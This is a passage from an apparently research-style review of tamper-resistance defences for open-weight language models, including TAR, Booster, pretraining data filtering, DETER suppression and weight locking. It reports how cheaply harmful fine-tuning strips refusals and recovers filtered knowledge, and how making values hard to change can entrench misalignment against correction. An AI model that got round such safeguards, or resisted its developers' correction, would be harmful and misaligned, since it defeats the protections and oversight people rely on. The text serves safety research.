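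| Harmful requests that succeeded after attack | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Conversation score before attack (refusal version) | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Guessing would give 25% on the knowledge questions, so TAR protected knowledge well in these tests. It protected refusals much less, cutting successful requests by 8.6 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the knowledge versions had 750 rounds of training and the refusal version had 100.

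Other researchers found smaller benefits. In TamperBench, the TAR model's worst-case score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of this loss occurred because the TAR model did not follow the answer format, but its accuracy was still only 24% when a judge ignored the format. The 0.12 reduction may also partly reflect lost capability, since a weaker model gives less specific and convincing answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on two other models.

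TAR also came last in the comparison by Dahlgren and Muhamed. Its high average safety score during fine-tuning, 0.917, means that the model answered only about 8% of four-option questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its capability score averaged only 0.144.

Defences of this kind can still protect against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one such defence, Booster, against a short attack in which only a small part of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model's score below 0.82. This fits a wider pattern that Casper and colleagues describe. Designers often report that their models resist thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack the same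 kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Defences added after training may fail because they hide knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning hazardous biology during pretraining. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the pretraining text for documents that contained at least two of those terms.

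The strong filter discarded every document flagged by a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. Keyword lists also catch a lot of harmless biology, so a weaker filter added a small classifier in the final stage only and discarded just the flagged documents that the classifier judged hazardous. This halved the number of documents lost in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

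The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered data, then tested them on questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also used a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models knew much less hazardous biology, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

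Filtering also made this knowledge harder to restore. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations on a chosen subject.

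Adding false information did not strengthen the protection. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology documents to include errors and mixed them into the final stage of pretraining, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology without giving them a coherent false account of it. Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting false beliefs with documents that all described the same consistent world.

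The filtered models could also use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so it complements filtering, but no combination held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information.

Even fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is a small obstacle for someone who has the right text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such run would cost less than $100. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. Undoing the filtering cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets behind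 such tests cost over $200,000 to create.

It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that missing information alone does not guarantee slow recovery, and that the filtered model's measured advantage can disappear.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

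Filtering removes text about a subject, but a model may still learn something about it from what remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed pages, making that text less probable.

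The table shows how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model with no filtering. A higher number means more resistance. RMU is a method that removes knowledge after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
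| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, even though the researchers used weaker suppression on the largest model. General text prediction barely got worse. The suppressed 1,030-million-parameter model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the one with filtering alone, probably because biology overlaps with medicine.

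The absolute amounts are small, however, and every model eventually recovered. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.010% of its pretraining. The smallest needed about 0.017% of its much shorter pretraining, so resistance did not grow relative to pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and none was larger than about a billion parameters. They also measured recovery mainly by how well the models predicted medical papers. At the end of the attack, the suppressed models still did worse on medical exam questions than those with filtering alone.

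Filtering alone seems far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted fine-tuning for up to about 3,000 times as many tokens. Much of this difference may come from the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, but answering questions about hazardous biology requires specific facts. The models also differ in size, training and subject, so we can't tell from the two figures which safeguard is stronger.

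### Why knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove

If a model has never learned a fact and cannot infer it, an attacker has to supply that fact. A disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, usually determines which of its existing abilities a model uses. A model that refuses a harmful request can also write a helpful answer to a similar harmless one, so fine-tuning only has to change which response it gives.

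A simplified calculation shows why restoring filtered knowledge can take more training data than removing refusals. If a model has no idea which of four options is right, each answer carries two bits of information. Teaching it 1,000 unrelated answers therefore requires 2,000 bits, because learning one does not help with the next. Complying instead of refusing is a single rule that applies to every request, so a few examples may be enough to teach it. Real facts are related, however, so a model that knows ordinary biology can infer some of what the filter removed, which makes its ignorance easier to undo than this calculation suggests.

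Several experiments fit this argument, including the one in which Baines and colleagues reversed a midtrained motive with 164 examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that dispositions can be just as easy to change for the better. After fine-tuning on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment, even when they came from a different domain.

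Filtering pretraining data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests do not depend on precise information from a small set of documents. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view, but add that even for knowledge, filtering seems to work less well for niche topics than for whole fields of science.

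Filtering is therefore unlikely to protect a model's values. Even if a developer removed every story in which someone deceives a friend, a useful model would still have to understand what other people believe and how they might be misled. A model with those skills needs little new information to deceive someone. Experiments that added 4chan text to pretraining suggest that removing examples of bad conduct may even make a model harder to correct. Filtering also did not protect the model that Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data, and the values in their models persisted only through harmless training.

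Suppression during pretraining might do better than filtering, because it trains directly against the unwanted behaviour. Glarou and Jaggi did not test it on values, and it would face the same difficulty as filtering. If deception and ordinary social understanding share many features, suppressing one would damage the other. Medicine and biology overlap enough that DETER affects both.

Reinforcement learning can give values some persistence. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits and compared it with a model given the same amount of other training. The rewarded model's good behaviour held up better under prompts designed to elicit harm and under harmful fine-tuning. This is evidence that developers can strengthen dispositions as well as hide or remove knowledge. It does not show how the model would fare against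 an attacker who searches for the most effective fine-tuning recipe, a test that most defences meant to preserve refusals have failed.

Missing knowledge can still limit the damage after a model's values have changed. A model willing to help build a weapon is less dangerous if it has never learned how. For open weights, filtering training data may therefore be more useful for limiting the harm from bad values than for preserving good ones. It does not protect against harms that require no special knowledge, such as manipulation or abuse.

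### Resistance to misuse and to correction

Anything that makes a model's values hard to change can also preserve bad ones. A developer may release a model with a political bias, a false belief or a hidden tendency to deceive, and discover the problem later. Users can repair their copies if the model's values are easy to change, but any protection the developer added to hinder attackers will also hinder these repairs.

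Consistency training penalises a model for giving inconsistent answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* warns that developers who use it can accidentally strengthen a coherent misalignment the model already has, and that someone could also do this deliberately. The paper considers the added risk modest, because an attacker would first have to make the model misaligned. It recommends testing a model's safety both before and after consistency training.

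Some defences make all fine-tuning require more computing resources, whatever its purpose. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, replace parts of a model with much deeper networks that compute nearly the same function. Running the model takes about as long as before, but training it takes far more memory because the results of every layer have to be stored. Attackers cannot avoid this by choosing different data. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the defence also hinders harmless users, such as a hospital adapting the model to its records or a researcher trying to remove a bias. They also note that no lock can stop an attacker who has the resources to train an equivalent model.

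If a developer can give a malleable model a new value with a few hundred examples, someone else can probably remove it with a similar number. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on correct examples suppressed misalignment. This helps a company that controls its model and can keep retraining it. For open weights, it also suggests that the repair may be no harder to undo than the misalignment was.

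The conflict is smaller for knowledge, because a developer can make one subject hard to learn and leave the rest of the model easy to adapt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that even the filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt could be useful, because a company with a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. Values are harder to separate this way. The ideal model would resist harmful changes and accept good ones, but a training method works only from text, and people disagree about which changes are good.

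A developer can partly avoid this problem by keeping a model malleable while looking for faults and adding resistance only just before release. Casper and colleagues recommend giving a small group access first and widening it in stages, so that developers can still change the safeguards if testers find a problem. This testing matters more when the final model will be more resistant, because any fault the testers miss will be harder for everyone else to fix.
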